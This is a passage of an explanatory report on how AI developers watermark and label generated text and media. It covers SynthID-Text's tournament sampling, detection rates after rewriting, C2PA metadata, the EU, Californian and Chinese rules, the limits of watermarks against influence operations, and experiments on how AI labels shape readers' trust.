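Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, published in *Nature* in 2024, leaves the model's probabilities unchanged on average. It chooses each token by running a tournament. Suppose a model is continuing the sentence "The weather today was cold and" and finds "grey" and "overcast" equally likely. The software draws several candidates according to those probabilities, perhaps eight, so there are usually about four of each. A secret key and the last few words determine each word's score in each round. The software compares the candidates in pairs, keeps the one with the higher score and breaks ties at random. It repeats this until one word is left, and the model writes that word.

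The scores depend on the preceding words, so "grey" wins in one sentence and "overcast" in another. The detector recalculates the scores and checks whether the words in a passage scored higher than chance would explain. If only one word fits, all the candidates are the same and the tournament changes nothing. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of the title of Newton's *Principia*, where only "Mathematica" can follow "Principia". A news report full of names and figures therefore carries a weaker mark than an essay. Google DeepMind (2024) likewise said the method works best on longer and more varied replies.

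In a live test on nearly 20 million Gemini replies, Google DeepMind gave some users watermarked text and others ordinary text, then compared how often each group clicked thumbs up or thumbs down. It found no statistically significant difference. In a separate study, people who compared answers side by side didn't notice a difference in quality either. This is strong evidence that a company can watermark text without annoying its customers. Neither study tested whether the watermark can still be detected when someone tries to evade it.

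OpenAI announced a text watermark, textGrain, on 5 October 2026. 樊 (2026), in *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号*, a Chinese newspaper article, includes a simplified explanation from Xiang Li, the first author of OpenAI's paper. In Li's example, a model is equally likely to write "warm" or "cold". Half the possible keys raise the probability of "warm" to 70 per cent and the other half lower it to 30, so the two words are still equally likely on average across all keys. But with any one key, the choice is less random. Entropy, a measure of randomness, is 1 bit for an even choice between two words and about 0.88 bits for a 70–30 choice, so the watermark removes about 0.12 bits in this case. TextGrain limits this loss. The limit matters because some earlier watermarks left no randomness once the key and preceding words were fixed, so a user who asked for ten versions of a slogan might get the same one ten times.

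According to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, OpenAI's detector found the company's text watermark in about 80 per cent of 200-token passages on psychology and 95 per cent of 400-token passages. Detection was substantially lower for mathematics. OpenAI had set the detector to raise a false alarm on 1 per cent of unmarked text. On 2 December, in *Keyrings and TextOrca*, Mistral reported detection rates of 91 to 95 per cent for its new watermark, at a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent. On a million human comments, that would mean about 1,000 false alarms, compared with 10,000 at OpenAI's rate.

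Rewriting weakens all these marks. 樊 reports that in OpenAI's tests on 400-token passages, changing 10 per cent of the words cut detection from 92 per cent to 66 per cent, and changing a quarter cut it to 17 per cent. Kirchenbauer and colleagues had earlier been more optimistic. They calculated that changing 200 tokens in an all-green text of 1,000 could turn at most 400 red, which would still leave the mark detectable ($z \approx 6.3$). Real watermarked text starts with far fewer green tokens than this example and is often much shorter. An operator who has a person edit every article may remove the mark unintentionally.

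### Signed records for images, audio and video

Provenance metadata can hold more information than a watermark. Under the standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), the software that makes a file attaches a record of which tool made it and what edits followed. The record includes a hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents, and the software signs the record with a private key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public certificate to detect changes to the record, and check the hash to detect changes to the file.

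The check establishes who signed the record and whether the file has changed, but not whether the signer told the truth. A checking tool also needs a list of trusted signers, since anyone can create a key and sign a claim with it. Adobe, the BBC and several camera makers use the standard, so as well as marking synthetic images, it can help a photographer support the claim that a picture is real.

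The record is easy to lose. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) lists uploads, format changes, resizing and screenshots among the causes. When a platform strips the record, viewers lose the signer's name, the editing history and the means to check either. In October 2025 *The Washington Post* uploaded a video made with OpenAI's Sora to eight social platforms, and only YouTube told viewers anything about its origin.

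OpenAI therefore adds Google's SynthID to images, which hides a pattern in the pixels that can survive a screenshot. The pattern carries far less information than the signed record. OpenAI's public checker looks for both, and if it finds neither, it reports no conclusion about where the image came from. People may still take that result as evidence that the image is not AI-made.

Metadata does little to identify AI-written text because it is lost when someone copies a paragraph out of the file. Signed metadata would therefore not have exposed the Iranian operation's articles once an editor had pasted them into a website.

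### Why OpenAI held back, and who marks text now

OpenAI had a text watermark long before textGrain. The Verge's *OpenAI won’t watermark ChatGPT text because its users could get caught* summarised a report in *The Wall Street Journal* that, by August 2024, the watermark had been ready for about a year and the company was divided over releasing it. Some ChatGPT users had said they would use ChatGPT less if its text were watermarked. OpenAI then gave its own reasons for hesitating (The Decoder, 2024). It said the watermark withstood small changes but was "trivial" to bypass by translating the text or having another model rewrite it. It also said the watermark might harm non-native speakers who used ChatGPT to improve their English.

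That second concern differs from the false alarms on TOEFL essays, where detectors mistook human writing for AI. A watermark detector could correctly find that ChatGPT had handled the text, and a teacher could still wrongly conclude that the student had no ideas of their own. The commercial motive is harder to assess. The technical objections were sound, as OpenAI's 2026 tests confirm, but the company went ahead once European law required a mark. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026) still calls text watermarking an early technology with significant limitations.

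| Developer | Text | Images and audio |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A version of SynthID-Text on supported models, worldwide | C2PA on supported image files |
| Google | SynthID-Text in Gemini | SynthID |
| OpenAI | textGrain, by default for eligible text in the EU; optional for API customers worldwide | C2PA and SynthID on images; SynthID on supported audio |
| Mistral | Keyrings, announced in December 2026 | Not covered by the announcement |

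Anthropic marks text in every region because it has no durable way to limit the mark to one. According to its *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, the mark now covers recent models and several older ones, though some of the older models may not carry it reliably under certain settings. In a Google developer forum thread, *Does Gemini API text output carry SynthID watermarking?*, someone first answered that API text carried no mark, then corrected the answer after checking with the team. Meta uses C2PA for synthetic media, according to InfoQ (2026).

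Few people can check text for these marks. OpenAI gives its detector to approved researchers and expert organisations. Anthropic's private preview is open to eligible regulators, police, journalists, fact-checkers, researchers and civil-society groups, among others. One reason to restrict access is that a public detector would let an operator keep editing a text until the mark disappeared. But with restricted access, a small newspaper deciding whether to print an article may have no way to check it. Each developer uses its own key, so a fact-checker who suspects a text is AI-made but doesn't know which model wrote it may have to consult several detectors.

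### The law in Europe, California and China

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act is the main reason text watermarks have spread so quickly. Stanciuc (2026) explains in *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude’s output worldwide* that the article sets different duties for providers, which supply AI systems, and deployers, which publish with them. Providers must make AI output detectable by machines. Deployers must visibly label deepfakes, as well as AI-written text that they publish to inform people about matters of public interest.

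These duties began to apply on 2 August 2026. According to Usercentrics' *The EU AI Act Deal*, a late amendment gave providers of systems already on the market until 2 December to mark their output. That grace period has just ended. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Publishers don't have to label older material, according to the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL.

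The European Commission published a voluntary code of practice on 10 June (Agence Europe, *European Commission publishes final voluntary ‘Code of Practice’*, 2026). About 190 organisations have signed it. If the Commission and the EU's AI Board assess the code positively, signatories can use it to demonstrate compliance. It is separate from the 2025 code, which covers manipulation as a systemic risk. It covers text, unlike the provenance pledges in the 2024 Munich accord.

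| | In force | Text | Images, audio and video | Social platforms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 50 | August 2026; December for marking by older systems | Machine-readable mark; visible label on some public-interest text | Machine-readable mark; visible label on deepfakes | No general duty to preserve marks |
| California, AI Transparency Act | August 2026 | Not covered | Hidden disclosure, optional visible label, free checking tool | From January 2027, large platforms must detect and show provenance data |
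| China, labelling measures | September 2025 | Visible labels and metadata | Visible labels and metadata | Must check metadata and label suspected AI content |

The EU's labelling rule exempts text that a person has reviewed and for which somebody takes editorial responsibility. This makes sense for a newspaper whose reporter used a model to tidy a paragraph. It could also cover a Russian state-media desk where an editor approves what Claude wrote, though LKM's automated articles would probably need a label if the network were still publishing in Europe. The requirement that providers add a hidden mark has no exception for editorial review. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg notes that this mark doesn't determine whether a company must also give readers a visible label.

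California's law applies to providers with more than a million monthly users. It does nothing about fake articles, but it addresses the removal of provenance data more directly than Article 50 does. From January, large platforms may not knowingly remove provenance data that meets recognised standards.

China puts the most work on platforms. They must label a post as AI-generated if they find AI metadata, as possibly AI-generated if the user declares it to be, and as suspected if they detect only traces of generation. Users who publish AI content must declare it. A service may supply a file without a visible label if the user asks and accepts responsibility, but it must keep a record for at least six months. None of these rules affect a Chinese operation that runs a model on its own machines and posts on X through fake American accounts.

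### Against the known operations

A watermark would be most useful against an operation that copies long text straight from a hosted model, as LKM's software did. The operators couldn't avoid the mark by asking Claude to leave it out. If the articles from a network of supposedly independent local newsrooms all carried Claude's mark, the network would be worth investigating. But the mark doesn't identify the user, so an outside investigator would still have to ask Anthropic to connect the articles to an account.

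In most other cases, a watermark gives too little information because it doesn't record who is posting. Even if every post in the data-centre campaign had carried a perfect OpenAI watermark, it would not have distinguished them from posts by the many real Americans who ask ChatGPT to help them write a complaint. The Burke Institute's copied scholarship would have carried no watermark, because people wrote it long before the institute stole it.

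Operators can also use models that don't mark their output. Watermarking happens as the model picks each token, and anyone who runs an open-weight model controls that step. The AI Act's exemption for open-source systems doesn't extend to Article 50, so a provider may still have a legal duty to mark output, but somebody running the model at home can switch the marking off. Cryptographers have tried hiding a mark in the model's weights instead. In experiments with two small models, the strongest attack reduced detection to 50 per cent only by ruining the text's quality. The method is promising for future releases but doesn't help with models people have already downloaded.

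True content can also carry a mark. If a newsroom has Claude translate a genuine interview, the whole translation carries the watermark because Claude chose every word. A politician who dislikes the interview could cite an accurate detection result to call the story an AI fake. The title of United Nations University's *Provenance, Not Proof* makes the general point that knowing where content came from doesn't prove whether it is true.

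Politicians can claim that real content is AI-generated without using a detector. In August 2024 Donald Trump falsely claimed this about a photograph of a crowd at a Kamala Harris rally. In a study published that year, Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested how well such denials work in five experiments with more than 15,000 Americans. People read or watched reports of real political scandals, and some then saw the politician dismiss the story as misinformation. The denial raised support for the politician when the report was written but did little when it was on video. Signed camera footage could help keep video harder to deny as fakes improve, but nothing comparable exists for written reports.

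### What labels do to belief

Readers may take a label saying that a text is AI-generated as a judgment on whether it is true. Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this with 4,976 people in Britain and the United States, in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated, even if true or human-made* (2024). The label made people rate headlines as less accurate and made them less willing to share them, whether the headlines were true or false and whether a person or a model had written them. The effect was about a third as large as that of labelling a headline false.

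A label like that makes people more suspicious without making them better at telling true from false. It also penalises publishers who comply, because covert operations won't label their articles. People may also trust unlabelled material more. In 2020, Gordon Pennycook and colleagues found that when some false headlines carried fact-checkers' warnings, people rated the false headlines without warnings as more accurate. Whether AI labels have the same effect will depend partly on how many readers expect every AI-written article to have one.

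Labels seem to have even less effect on how persuasive an argument is. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Isabel Gallegos and colleagues showed 1,601 Americans AI-written messages about policies such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some people were told that an AI had written the message, some that a human expert had, and the rest saw no label. The messages moved opinion by 9.74 percentage points on average. More than nine in ten of those shown a label believed it, but it had no significant effect on how much their opinions changed, how accurate they thought the message was or whether they would share it.

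The two results are compatible. Readers have almost nothing to judge a headline by except its source, so a note about the source matters. A policy message gives reasons, which readers can find convincing whoever wrote them. This also fits *Just the Facts*, where warnings about the AI's purpose made no detectable difference.

The label's wording also matters. In their second experiment, Altay and Gilardi found that people distrusted "AI-generated" headlines because they assumed a model had written them with no human involvement. The distrust largely went away when the researchers explained that AI had only helped with clarity and style. Honest newsrooms would want this milder wording, but so would the Iranian operators who used ChatGPT to polish articles attributed to invented journalists.
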